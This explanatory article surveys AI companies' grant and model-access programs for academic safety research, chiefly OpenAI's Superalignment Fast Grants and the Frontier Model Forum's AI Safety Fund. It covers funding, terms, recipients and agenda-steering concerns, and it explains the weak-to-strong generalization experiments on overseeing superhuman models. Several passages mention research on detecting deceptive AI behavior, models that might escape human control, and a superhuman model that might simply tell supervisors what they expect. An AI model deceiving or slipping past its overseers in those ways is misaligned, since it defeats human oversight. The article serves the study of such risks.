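# AI developers' grant and model-access programs for academic safety researchers

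## What are these programs, and why do AI developers run them?

AI safety research is the study of how AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Much of it concerns alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to act as its makers and users intend. The most capable general-purpose models come from a handful of companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, known as frontier developers. Since 2022, and mostly since 2023, these companies have given academics and other outside researchers money for safety research, free use of their models, or access to models not yet released to the public.

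The first generative AI systems came from universities, but by 2024 industry was producing 90 percent of notable AI models, according to *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Budgets explain much of the shift. In 2021 the US government allocated $1.5 billion to non-defence academic AI research, and Google spent as much on its DeepMind laboratory alone.

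A university group that wants to study a leading model needs money, permission or both. Most outsiders pay to use a model through an API, an interface for sending requests to a model that runs on the developer's computers. This gives them black-box access, meaning they can send inputs and see outputs but cannot inspect the model's internals. White-box access covers the model's weights (the numbers set by training) and its internal activations (the numbers it computes while producing an answer). Researchers need the developer's consent for white-box access to a leading company's own models and for any work on models it has not released. Open-weight models are the exception, since anyone with enough computing power can download their weights and run them.

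Permission matters even for public models, because red-teaming, which means testing a system by deliberately trying to make it fail or cause harm, can look much like abuse to the developer. OpenAI holds safety researchers to its ordinary usage policies and lets anyone whose account it has suspended by mistake appeal. A safe harbor would go further by promising not to sue or suspend researchers who test a system in good faith and follow set rules.

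### Cash, credits and access

A cash grant can pay for anything in a research budget, including salaries, computers and experiment participants. In December 2023, for example, OpenAI launched the $10 million *Superalignment Fast Grants* with Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, for research on keeping superhuman AI safe. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, also has an *AI Safety Fund* worth somewhat over $10 million. The four companies paid into it alongside several philanthropic donors.

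API credits are a prepaid allowance that researchers can spend only on using a developer's models. Companies usually hand them out through a researcher access program, which gives approved outsiders credits, early access or other benefits that ordinary customers do not get. OpenAI offers up to $1,000 of credits, which expire after a year. Microsoft's *Accelerating Foundation Models Research*, which has since ended, was open to academics in many fields. It gave projects up to $20,000 of credits for Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, where they could use OpenAI's models among others. A dollar of credits probably costs the developer less than a dollar of cash, at least where it charges more for requests than they cost to serve.

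Early or deeper access to models is the scarcest kind of support. Anthropic let selected safety researchers use its model Claude from 2022, before customers could buy it, according to its *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI*. But its larger credit scheme, the External Researcher Access Program, excludes access to nonpublic or experimental models.

These kinds of support do not substitute for one another. An uplift study, for instance, compares how well people do a task with and without help from an AI model, so researchers have to recruit participants and usually pay them, which they can't do with credits. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, most of them academics, and found that shortages of time, funding and participants were the main barriers to research with human subjects. Some programs combine forms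 of support. Microsoft (2024), for example, paired $20,000 of credits with $50,000 of unrestricted funding for colleges that serve minority students.

### Gifts, grants and contracts

How much a company may demand in return for cash depends on the legal form of the payment. The University of Illinois, in *Gift vs. Grant*, describes a gift as money that the donor gives irrevocably, with nothing owed in return. The university does not have to return unspent money, report its research results or give up any rights in inventions and data. A donor may name a purpose or research area for a gift, or make it unrestricted and leave the use of the money open.

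A restricted grant pays for a particular project over a set period. The investigator defines the objectives, the university normally reports once a year, and the sponsor can revoke the award and take back unused money. The university keeps the intellectual property and publishes freely. Under a sponsored-research contract, which is closer to a purchase, the company may define the work, set a delivery date, withhold payment until it has the result, and insist on reviewing or even approving publications. Research sponsors, unlike gift donors, may also have the right to audit the spending, according to *Gift vs Grant*, a guide from UNT Health, a Texas university.

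UIDP's *Contract Accord 11*, a guide for universities and companies that work together, likewise recommends that a company consider a gift when it is content with a general description of the research area and needs no statement of work, deliverables or budget. A gift therefore gives the company the least legal control, but the company can still choose the field, and a professor who hopes for a second gift has a reason to please the donor. Credits do not fit neatly into any of these forms, because whoever uses them must also accept the developer's terms of use.

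### Why the companies pay

OpenAI made the fullest case for paying outsiders in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, which announced a $7.5 million grant in February 2026. It argued that no single organization can make advanced AI safe, and that independent teams can pursue ideas that do not fit any one company's roadmap. It also acknowledged that today's dominant methods might not scale, which would make research built on different assumptions especially valuable. OpenAI said in the same announcement that the labs are uniquely placed to do work that needs frontier models and a great deal of computing, which may well be true but also implies that outsiders should leave that work to the labs.

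The companies also want more people in the field. OpenAI did not require applicants for its fast grants to have experience in alignment, and said it was "especially excited to bring new people into the field". Another reason is outside testing. The Frontier Model Forum lists among the purposes of its fund standardized third-party evaluations, which are tests of a company's models by people who do not work for it. In Microsoft's *AI for all*, Evelyne Viegas, who ran academic programs at Microsoft Research, said that academics need industry's computing capacity and that their "different viewpoints could shape what we're doing."

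Developers' own statements point to recruitment as one motive. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), which set out the project behind the fast grants, urged successful machine-learning researchers to switch to alignment, then immediately invited them to apply for jobs at the company. OpenAI (2026) described its Safety Fellowship, a five-month program for outside researchers, as a way to develop "the next generation of talent". Anthropic, which runs a similar program, wrote that earlier outside collaborations had helped it to "speed up progress towards our AI safety priorities".

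In its call for applications for credits, OpenAI invites red-teaming methods that help developers deploy their technology responsibly, which gives some support to the suspicion that academics serve as cheap testers. A researcher who finds a serious flaw with $1,000 of credits costs the company far less than an employee would. There may also be a sales motive. When OpenAI offered free use of its models to 100,000 scientists in July 2026, SiliconANGLE (2026) pointed out that those scientists' colleagues might later buy subscriptions or build software on the paid API.

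Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* that companies have a reason to care who produces evidence of harm, because such evidence can lead to rules that cut an industry's profits. Academic research looks more legitimate than a company's own, and the company can keep some control by choosing whom to support. They call joint projects "performative collaboration" when a company sets them up mainly for its own practical ends, such as good publicity. Their chief example is Social Science One, through which Facebook promised data to academics. The researchers waited almost two years for the data, which turned out to omit nearly half of the users whose political preferences were known.

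Most of that evidence comes from social media, tobacco, soft drinks and medicine, and applies to AI safety grants only by analogy. The tobacco comparison is imperfect, since tobacco companies hid the dangers of their product, while OpenAI was paying people to study how its future products might escape human control. A closer parallel is what Bak-Coleman and colleagues call industrial distraction, in which a company funds sound research on one cause of harm and so draws attention away from another. Their example is Coca-Cola's support for research on inactivity and obesity. A critic could say the same of grants for research on superhuman AI if they drew attention away from the harms of present systems, but would have to show that the grants displaced other work.

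### How large the programs are

The early programs were small, and most were for safety research. By 2026 the sums had grown, and much of the new support was for science in general or came from companies other than the frontier developers. OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, the July 2026 offer to scientists, is part of a commitment of more than $250 million through 2027 that is not specific to safety. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers credits for Tinker, its service for further training open-weight models. *NVIDIA donates $250 million to AI safety research in UK* (Carrillo, 2026) reports a far larger donation from the chipmaker, all of it in computing power. Companies have also contributed to government funds. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, runs the Alignment Project with contributions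 from Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and others, and has announced 60 awards.

| Date | Sponsor and program | Size | Form of support |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2022 | Anthropic, research access to Claude | Selected cases | Early access |
| August 2023 | Microsoft, Accelerating Foundation Models Research | Up to $20,000 per project | Cloud credits |
| October 2023 | Frontier Model Forum, AI Safety Fund | Over $10 million in total | Cash grants |
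| December 2023 | OpenAI with Eric Schmidt, Superalignment Fast Grants | $10 million in total; $100,000 to $2 million per grant | Cash grants |
| 2024 | Anthropic, Fellows Program | 10 to 15 fellows for six months | Funding and mentoring |
| February 2025 (reopened) | OpenAI, Researcher Access Program | Up to $1,000 per award | API credits |
| July 2025 | UK AI Security Institute with company and other donors, Alignment Project | Over £15 million, later £27 million | Cash grants, with optional computing |
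| April 2026 | OpenAI, Safety Fellowship | Five months per fellow | Stipend, computing, credits and mentoring |
| July 2026 | OpenAI, ChatGPT for Academic Researchers | 100,000 researchers through 2027 | Free use of models, for all sciences |
| August 2026 | Thinking Machines Lab, Safety Research Grants | Up to $50,000 per award | Credits |
| October 2026 | NVIDIA, donation to UK safety research | $250 million over five years | Computing power |

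For comparison, the US National Science Foundation (NSF), a main public funder of American academic science, made 8,377 new competitive awards in fiscal 2025, averaging $260,362 each, according to Monmouth University's *The National Science Foundation (Special Edition of The Grant Advocate)*. The fast grants and the AI Safety Fund together, at about $20 million, would have paid for about 77 such awards. OpenAI's top grant of $2 million was worth nearly eight, while $1,000 of credits is less than half a percent of one. OpenAI was generous to students. Its one-year fellowship provided $150,000, half as a stipend and half for computing and research costs, which is more than half the average NSF award.

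Small sums can still matter to a lab with few other sources of funding. The National Science Foundation turned down about four in five proposals in 2025. It then planned to make 46 percent fewer grants in fiscal 2026 than its average for 2021 to 2024, according to a report in *Nature* that the American Institute of Physics cited.

### Steering and selection

The hardest question about these programs is whether they change what academics study. Agenda steering occurs when a funder or supplier of access causes researchers to change what they choose to study. It differs from selection, in which a funder picks people who were already doing the work it likes and their choice of topic stays the same.

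A company's list of grants does not show whether the money changed what researchers study. Suppose that 10 of 100 university labs work on scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI systems on work that people cannot easily check themselves, and a company awards ten grants for it. If the grants go to those ten labs, they have more to spend, but the number of labs in the area stays the same. If the grants go to ten labs that give up fairness research to get them, the number doubles and ten fairness projects disappear. The list would show ten grants for scalable oversight in either case. Telling the cases apart requires knowing what the winners would have studied without the money. The closest evidence is the winners' earlier publications and the later work of similar applicants the company turned down.

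Selection can still change a field. In *Experimentation by industrial selection*, Holman and Bruner (2017) argued from the history of medicine and a formal model that industry funding can bias a research community without corrupting anyone in it, as long as scientists use different methods and the profession rewards merit. A company funds the scientists whose methods tend to give results it likes, and the extra money helps them publish more and rise further. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe this in heart medicine, where drug companies backed researchers whose methods tended to find anti-arrhythmic drugs safe and effective, and those researchers often became prominent. Students then choose their topics in a field that the money has already reshaped, so selecting among professors can also steer the next generation.

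Steering is also not always hidden or harmful. OpenAI openly asked people to switch to alignment, which was sensible if alignment was an important problem with too few people working on it. Critics worry about what work those people left behind and who chose their new topic. According to *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, companies' own AI research concentrates on alignment and pre-release testing, and pays less attention to problems such as bias in systems already in use. Critics fear that steering pulls other researchers toward the same pattern. Gnewuch (2025) found in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* that industry-funded AI papers increasingly cite one another, and asked whether the largest technology companies might be gaining control over research topics. But either selection or steering would produce this clustering.

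## How did OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants work, and what became of them?

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to find ways of controlling AI systems smarter than people. The fast grants paid outsiders to work on the same problem. OpenAI announced the grants on December 14, 2023, and took applications until February 18, 2024. By late May 2024, it had disbanded the team.

OpenAI believed that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, could arrive within ten years, and it designed the program for speed. Academic labs, nonprofits and individual researchers could apply for $100,000 to $2 million, and graduate students for a $150,000 fellowship. OpenAI promised an answer by March 17, within four weeks of the deadline. It aimed to transfer the money within a month of preliminary approval, according to its *Indirect costs / overhead policy*. On that schedule,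 a successful lab would have been paid about four months after the launch.

### Whose money it was

OpenAI described the $10 million program as a partnership with Eric Schmidt but did not say in the announcement how much each side paid. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants* wrote, without giving a source, that at least half of the money came from Schmidt Futures, Schmidt's philanthropic organization, and that OpenAI only publicized and administered the grants.

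Tax records are consistent with Schmidt having funded half of the pool, but they don't confirm it. The nonprofit that controls OpenAI's for-profit companies files a public tax return every year. It reported $1,611 in contributions in 2022, $5,023,159 in 2023, when the grants launched, and $4,433 in 2024. A single $5 million gift from Schmidt would explain the jump in 2023, but charities of this kind don't have to name their donors publicly, so the money could have come from someone else.

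Some of the grant money was originally meant for prizes. Collin Burns, a researcher on the Superalignment team, mentioned more than $2 million in prizes in a talk, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a few days before the launch. FAR.AI, an AI safety organization, later noted on its page for the talk that OpenAI had moved the money into the fast grants and would no longer offer the prizes. This probably helped academics, since a lab that cannot afford the computing up front has little use for a prize that pays only those who succeed, and only afterwards.

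### The research OpenAI asked for

OpenAI said it was particularly interested in three research directions. The first was weak-to-strong generalization, or how a very capable model behaves after learning from a less capable supervisor. The second was interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, which OpenAI hoped might lead to an AI lie detector. The third was scalable oversight, particularly using AI systems to help people evaluate the work of other AI systems.

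A longer, open-ended list followed. It included honesty, adversarial robustness (how well a model withstands inputs designed to make it fail), chain-of-thought faithfulness (whether the reasoning a model writes out is the reasoning that led to its answer), and building tests and testbeds.

These topics overlap heavily with the team's own plan. When OpenAI introduced the team in July 2023, it planned work on scalable oversight, generalization, robustness and automated interpretability, and it planned to train misaligned models on purpose to check that its methods would catch them. Only this last item has no obvious counterpart among the grant topics. Five of the twelve people who wrote OpenAI's paper on weak-to-strong generalization, including Burns, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, are also listed as contributors to the grant announcement.

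In the FAQ entry *Do you have any advice for my grant application?*, OpenAI advised applicants to explain crisply why their work mattered for the alignment of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Even a good proposal on bias in today's hiring software would have been hard to justify on those grounds.

### Weak-to-strong generalization

OpenAI published *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) on the day it announced the grants, giving applicants a worked example of the kind of research it wanted. The paper starts from a weakness in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of aligning models. People rate a model's outputs, and training makes highly rated outputs more likely. This works as long as people can tell good outputs from bad ones. If a superhuman model wrote a million lines of complicated code, nobody could reliably judge whether the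 code was safe to run.

Nobody had a superhuman model to experiment on, so the researchers moved the whole problem down a level. A small model took the place of the human supervisor, and a large model took the place of the superhuman one. All the models had been through pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a huge amount of text, and the experiment then used fine-tuning, which is further training on labeled examples of a particular task. It had three steps:

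1. Fine-tune a small model on correct answers. This is the weak supervisor. Have it label new examples, some of which it will get wrong.
2. Fine-tune a large model on those flawed labels. This is the student.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct answers. Its score is the strong ceiling, an estimate of what the large model can do with perfect supervision.

The researchers then calculated how much of the distance between the supervisor and the ceiling the student had covered, which they called the performance gap recovered:

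performance gap recovered = (student's score − weak supervisor's score) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor's score)

Suppose the supervisor gets 60 percent of test questions right, the ceiling is 80 percent, and the student gets 72 percent. The student has recovered 12 of a possible 20 points, or 60 percent of the gap. A student that copied all of its supervisor's answers, including the mistakes, would score 60 percent on the test and recover none of the gap. The measure can make small gains look large. If the supervisor scored 78 percent and the student 79, with the same ceiling, the student would have recovered half the gap by scoring one point higher than the supervisor.

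The idea is that a large model can outperform the small model that taught it because it can already do the task from pretraining, and the labels only have to show which task is wanted. For example, a small model might label film reviews as positive or negative but mislabel sarcastic ones. A large model that can recognize sarcasm might learn from those labels to separate praise from complaint, and so get the sarcastic reviews right. Or it might learn to predict the small model's labels, including its errors. The experiment tests which of these happens.

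Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute differed by up to a factor of ten million. The "GPT-2-level" supervisor was a small model from this family, not GPT-2 itself. Across 22 language tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, students nearly always beat their supervisors. GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when a GPT-2-level model supervised it, though the median recovery was only about 25 percent for the smallest supervisor and the largest student.

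The researchers improved the results by adding an auxiliary confidence loss, a term in the training objective that rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions even where they contradict the supervisor's labels. This raised the median for the smallest supervisor and largest student to nearly 80 percent, which put GPT-4 close to the level of GPT-3.5 on these tasks. The term helped mainly when the two models were far apart in size, and it slightly hurt smaller students.

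Results on chess puzzles were more mixed. Students recovered more than 40 percent of the gap when the supervisor was not much smaller, but almost nothing when it was tiny, and for any given supervisor a larger student recovered less. Bootstrapping improved these results by placing two intermediate models of increasing size between the original supervisor and the final student, with each model supervising the next. It brought only small gains on language tasks in early trials.

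The least encouraging results came from reward modeling, the task closest to real alignment work. A reward model predicts which of two answers a person would prefer, and companies use it in place of human raters in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). When the researchers trained reward models on ChatGPT's preference data, students usually recovered about 10 percent of the gap and almost never more than 20 percent. Extra training on the conversations, without the human preferences, added roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF, today's standard method, will probably work poorly on superhuman models unless researchers improve it.

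They also looked at how much students copied their supervisors' mistakes. On the reward-modeling task, when the gap between student and supervisor was large, the student's accuracy often rose at first, then fell well before it finished one pass through its training data, because it began learning the supervisor's mistakes. Yet larger students repeated those mistakes less often than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to memorize them. This is good evidence that students were using knowledge of their own, at least on these tasks.

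On many of the language tasks, showing the largest models five solved examples in the prompt worked about as well as fine-tuning them. If the knowledge is that easy to elicit, recovering it from flawed labels is less of an achievement, and the same approach might not work for knowledge that is harder to elicit.

Burns and colleagues raised much the same worry, because their models had read human writing that probably included many of the test tasks in some form, such as simple science questions. A superhuman model's most important abilities may never have appeared in any text, which could make them harder to draw out. As a partial check, they used AlexNet, an old image classifier, to supervise newer vision models pretrained without classification labels. The newer models still did much better than AlexNet.

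The real problem could also be harder than the experiment because future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think. People wrote much of their training data, whereas GPT-4 never had to learn to imitate small language models. A superhuman model might therefore easily give whatever answer its human supervisor would give. The researchers also checked their methods against correct answers many times during development, which would be impossible on tasks that no human can judge. They did hold back GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks until late. They did not test whether a model trained against the resulting reward model would exploit its flaws. They presented the methods as proofs of concept and did not recommend using them in products.

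### What later work has found

Weak-to-strong generalization suited academics unusually well. The experiment requires only two models of different strength, with no human participants or access to a secret model, and OpenAI released its code. In *Weak-to-strong generalization*, its summary for a general audience, OpenAI also said it wanted others to make the experiment more like the real problem, find methods that scale, and work out when and why those methods succeed.

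Other researchers adopted the setup. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) uses the same three steps and measure, and cites earlier studies that did too. In 2024, Scherlis and colleagues reproduced the setup with open-weight models, which outsiders could download, unlike the GPT-4 models OpenAI had used.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) built on that reproduction and offered another explanation for the gains, which is that the teacher and student have complementary knowledge. The teacher has been trained on the task and gets some questions right that the student would miss, while the student knows other things from its own pretraining. Combining the two could explain how a student that starts at 60 percent accuracy can learn from a teacher with 70 percent and end up at 75. The study measured how similar each teacher and student were before training,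 using 12 pairs of models and 15 of OpenAI's language tasks, to see whether similarity predicted the gain.

The explanation matters for safety. If the student's gains come only from knowledge it already had, the supervisor just needs to draw that knowledge out. But if they also depend on the supervisor knowing different things, a supervisor that shares the student's blind spots will be much less useful. That would be a problem for any plan to have AI systems oversee one another, since models trained on similar data may well make similar mistakes.

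Theorists have meanwhile been trying to answer OpenAI's question about when and why the effect occurs. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), according to its subtitle, explains it as eliciting features from knowledge the strong model already has. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) examines what pretraining contributes. Part of its proof shows that if a student starts close enough to its target, training keeps it nearby, and a bound on its remaining distance shrinks with each step toward a floor, apart from some random noise. This fits the intuition that a supervisor's flawed labels work best on a model that is already nearly right. But such proofs hold for simplified models of learning, and they are far from enough to justify trusting the method on a superhuman system.

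### What grantees owed OpenAI

OpenAI asked for little in return. Grantees had to email a brief progress update every quarter and submit a write-up of the research at the end, usually satisfied by a published paper. OpenAI also expected them to publish their results or otherwise make them public, which protects academics from a common risk of company funding, that the sponsor withholds results it dislikes.

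OpenAI said its funding to universities would generally be a "gift", but it also asked for quarterly emails, a budget and a timeline with milestones. It kept the option of paying some multi-year grants in annual installments, each after a light review of progress. Professors awaiting later payments would have had some reason to stay close to their original plans.

The fine print does not mention intellectual property. OpenAI linked to a sample grant agreement but told universities that their agreements would differ and that it would negotiate acceptable terms. The "gift" label favored universities, which keep their intellectual property rights under a true gift, but the signed agreements would determine who held the rights.

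OpenAI was stricter about overhead, the charge that universities add to research budgets for buildings, administration and other shared costs. It capped overhead at 10 percent of a project's direct costs, so at least $200,000 of a $220,000 award would go to the research itself. For the fellowship, OpenAI hoped to bypass the university's administration altogether by paying the $75,000 for computing and research costs directly to the student, who would decide how to use it.

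OpenAI also planned to invite the winners to a shared Slack workspace with its own researchers and others in the field, and to arrange office hours. For someone new to alignment, this contact might have been as valuable as the money, since it would show them which problems the experts took seriously. It would also have given OpenAI's staff an easy way to influence the research without putting any conditions in a contract.

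### Who received the money

The University of Virginia, one of the recipients, reported that OpenAI funded 50 of 2,700 proposals, or just under 2 percent. The National Science Foundation funded roughly one in five proposals in 2025. Even if every applicant to OpenAI had asked for the minimum of $100,000, the requests would have totaled $270 million, or 27 times the pool.

OpenAI would have had to review almost 100 proposals a day, including weekends, to answer everyone within four weeks. It told applicants to keep the main application short, which would have helped, but quick decisions on short proposals may have favored people whose names or universities the reviewers already knew. The competition may also have affected applicants it did not fund, since around 2,650 of them had at least thought up a project on superhuman AI, some perhaps for the first time.

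The nonprofit's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 contains a partial list of winners. It has 14 payments labeled "Superalignment Research Grant", to 13 American institutions:

| Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon University | $950,000 |
| University of California, Berkeley | $950,000 |
| Stanford University | $524,000 |
| Harvard University | $518,000 |
| Princeton University | $420,000 |
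| University of Michigan (two grants) | $272,000 |
| EleutherAI | $250,000 |
| Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago | $230,000 |
| University of Virginia | $200,000 |
| University of Texas at Austin | $180,000 |
| Cornell University | $150,000 |
| University of Pennsylvania | $150,000 |
| Washington University in St. Louis | $133,000 |
| **Total** | **$4,927,000** |

All of these are universities or academic institutes except EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group. The five largest recipients, all well-known research universities, got 68 percent of the money. The median payment was $215,000, and no payment came near the advertised maximum of $2 million.

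The list accounts for about half of the $10 million and, if each payment was a single award, at most 14 of the 50 awards. If OpenAI spent the rest of the money on the other 36, they averaged about $141,000. That is close to the value of a student fellowship, so many of the missing awards may have been fellowships. But the nonprofit reported no grants to individuals or foreign organizations in 2024. If OpenAI paid students directly, as it hoped to, the money must have come from another part of the company or from Schmidt's share of the funding, or been paid in a later year. The two payments of exactly $150,000, to Cornell and Pennsylvania, might be fellowships that went through the universities.

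It is unclear whether OpenAI ever published a full list of grantees. The tax return omits the researchers' names and projects, so it doesn't show whether they worked on weak-to-strong generalization, interpretability or something else, or whether they were new to alignment. Since OpenAI expected grantees to publish, the acknowledgments in their papers are probably the best place to look for the rest. That search would underrepresent projects that failed or changed direction, because they are less likely to end in a paper.

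### The end of the Superalignment team

OpenAI had promised the Superalignment team 20 percent of the computing power it had as of July 2023. On May 21, 2024, Fortune (2024) reported that the team never got it, citing half a dozen people familiar with the team's work. By then OpenAI had disbanded the team after a series of resignations, amid accusations that the company was putting product launches ahead of safety. Leike, who had led the team with Sutskever, was among those who left.

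If OpenAI kept to its timetable, most winners received their first payment by mid-April, about a month before the team disbanded. The tax return doesn't give payment dates, but it shows that OpenAI paid out nearly $5 million during the year. In that respect, outside researchers fared better than the company's own team, which was still waiting for its computing power.

Later installments are harder to trace. The nonprofit recorded no unpaid grants at the end of 2024. That could mean either that it had paid everything it owed or that any remaining payments still depended on progress reviews and did not yet count as debts.

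The Superalignment team was gone within about two months of the promised decision date, so grantees could no longer discuss weak-to-strong generalization with the team that ran the original experiment. This put the mentoring at greater risk than the money, because mentoring depended on people. Other OpenAI researchers could have kept the Slack and office hours going, but it is unclear whether they did.

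OpenAI had hoped to continue the student fellowship if the first year went well, but it is also unclear whether it ever offered a second round. The Safety Fellowship of 2026 is a separate program. OpenAI's other large contribution that year was $7.5 million for independent alignment research. It gave the money to the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project instead of running its own competition, and Renaissance Philanthropy, an outside organization, helps administer the grant.

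## What did the AI Safety Fund pay for, and who decided?

OpenAI built the fast grants around its own team's research plan. The AI Safety Fund, which it had announced two months earlier with Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, linked the companies to researchers less directly. The four companies and philanthropists pooled their money, and an outside nonprofit, the Meridian Institute, was to distribute it. Meridian closed in 2025, and the companies' own association, the Frontier Model Forum, took over the fund.

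The companies chose the fund's subject at the start. In their joint announcement of October 25, 2023, which OpenAI published as *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023), they said the fund would mainly support new ways of evaluating and red-teaming models for dangerous capabilities. They also called it an important part of keeping a promise they had made to the White House earlier that year to help outsiders find and report vulnerabilities in their systems.

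### Whose money it was

The philanthropic backers were Eric Schmidt, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and the McGovern and Packard foundations. The announcement gave a total of over $10 million, though according to a footnote, Packard had not yet formally committed its share. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) puts the total at $12 million.

The companies and the Forum reported only a combined figure, but two of the philanthropic gifts are on record. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation's *Foundation awards $66.4 million to advance AI and data solutions* (2023) lists $1 million to the Meridian Institute for the fund. *Meridian Prime*, Cause IQ's nonprofit database entry for the Meridian entity that issued the fund's calls for proposals, lists another $1 million from one of the Schmidt family's charities. It also lists $1 million from Founders Pledge for general support,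 which may have had nothing to do with AI.

Philanthropy therefore supplied at least $2 million, and the companies at most about $10 million. If Packard and Tallinn also gave $1 million each, the four companies would have given about $8 million, an average of $2 million each, but this is guesswork. The split matters because an administrator that depends on four companies for most of its money has some reason to keep them happy.

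### The invited first round

The companies had promised a call for proposals within a few months, but the fund began with "solicited grantees", researchers it had approached itself, according to the Frontier Model Forum's April 2024 update, *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. Its first open calls came in November 2024, 13 months after the launch.

Inviting people is a reasonable way to start when only a few groups can do the work, but it favors groups the funder already knows. It also makes the fund's influence harder to study, because there are no rejected applicants whose later work could be compared with the grantees'.

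The first round gave $4 million to 12 recipients, an average of about $333,000. They worked on biosafety evaluations, methods for dealing with dangerous capabilities, and ways to identify deceptive AI behavior. The fund planned to name them on its website in July 2024 and posted an update on its grantmaking that November. The Forum's annual report describes the work of only two grantees, SecureBio and Nemesys Insights. Both had finished by mid-2025, months before the second round's awards, so their grants almost certainly came from the first.

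SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, built the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark (a standard set of questions for comparing models) with 322 questions about laboratory work on viruses. It tests whether a model can give practical help when laboratory work goes wrong, and it includes original photographs and microscope images. This makes it a better guide to misuse than the many benchmarks that test textbook knowledge, since people with bad intentions can already find textbooks.

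A model's score on such a test means little without human experts' scores to compare it with. Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* (2025) records a $37,000 grant, separate from the fund's support, for a study of how a group of experts performed on the test.

It is harder to tell from the funder's reporting whether AI developers have used the test. In *Latest from the FMF* (June 2025), the Frontier Model Forum said the questions were available to safety teams, regulators and academic researchers, but it reported no model's score and named no company that had run the test. The safety reports that developers publish with their models would be better evidence.

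Nemesys Insights produced a second benchmark of about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats. It follows the stages through which such a threat could develop, so that evaluators can see where a model would add the most danger and put safeguards there first. The Forum counted this work as complete in June 2025, but in December it was still holding back the dataset and related papers for a review of information hazards (the risk that publication would help someone cause harm). The fund had said in April 2024 that research outcomes would be publicly available on its website. The delay is easy to defend for this subject, but it kept outside researchers from checking or using the benchmark.

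Neither benchmark can show whether a person with an AI model's help would succeed in a real laboratory. To test this, the Forum joined Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that works on preventing pandemics, to pay for a separate uplift study. Novices would attempt a laboratory procedure, some with a leading AI model and some with only the internet. A board of biosafety and national security experts would review the results and decide whether and when to release them. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues reported a trial much like this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Among 153 novices, AI help made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks.

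### What the open calls asked for

The second round was open to academic labs, nonprofits, independent researchers and companies with a social mission. The AI Safety Fund set out the terms in three requests for proposals (RFPs). It published its *RFP* (2024) for biosecurity and its *RFP* (2024) for cybersecurity on the same day, and its *RFP* (2024) for AI agents, which are systems that take actions with little supervision, a month later.

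| Call | Opened | Proposals due | Largest budget | What a project had to focus on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | November 18, 2024 | January 20, 2025 | $600,000 | Frontier models, their applications, or relevant tools |
| Cybersecurity | November 18, 2024 | January 20, 2025 | $600,000 | Frontier models and their deployed versions |
| AI agents | December 16, 2024 | January 31, 2025 | $500,000 | Frontier models and their deployed versions |

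In biosecurity, the fund mostly wanted tests of whether models could help someone misuse biology. It also invited work on removing dangerous knowledge from models and making open-weight models' safeguards harder to remove. The cybersecurity call covered tests of models' offensive abilities, uplift studies, forecasts, and work with psychologists on threats that exploit people instead of software. The agents call was the broadest, ranging from ways to verify an agent's identity to scalable oversight and techniques for marking AI-generated media.

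The listed topics were examples, and applicants could propose others within each field, but the fund was quite exacting about method. It wanted uplift studies in cybersecurity to recruit people with relevant backgrounds and to compare AI help with alternatives such as internet access or coaching from an expert. That is good advice, because if people with an AI model beat people with no help, the result might only show that any help is useful.

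Each call listed the same eight criteria but gave no weights for them. Two of them favored applied work. Under "impact", reviewers considered whether the results could be put to practical use, and under "relevance", the research had to apply directly to frontier models. A mathematician with a theorem about simplified learning systems would have struggled on both. Applicants also had to show that the project was feasible and have a plan for getting feedback from other researchers. For qualifications, the fund asked about degrees, publications and past projects, but it would consider newcomers with a well-defined project, particularly if they had expert advisers.

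The remaining criteria were ethics, equity and accessibility. Applicants needed a procedure for handling security-sensitive findings, including unexpected ones, and had to explain how the project would advance diversity in research. The fund preferred open-source licensing for their work, and applicants who wanted to restrict access had to argue that openness would cause harm or compromise privacy. This default suits academics, who need to publish, but the most sensitive projects were the most likely to qualify for the exception, as the bacterial benchmark already had.

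All projects had to finish within a year. The largest budgets were about twice the average National Science Foundation award, but a year is short for a university lab that must first hire someone, and it covers only part of a doctorate. An organization that already employed evaluators could start at once. The application period was also short. The University of California, Santa Cruz, sent the first two calls to its researchers on December 4, nine days after the fund's deadline for questions (UCSC, 2024).

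### The deployed-model rule

In April 2024 the fund said it would support only research on versions of frontier models that were already in use. It repeated the rule in slightly looser words in its cybersecurity and agents calls. The fund gave no reason in these documents for the rule, which greatly affected what researchers could propose.

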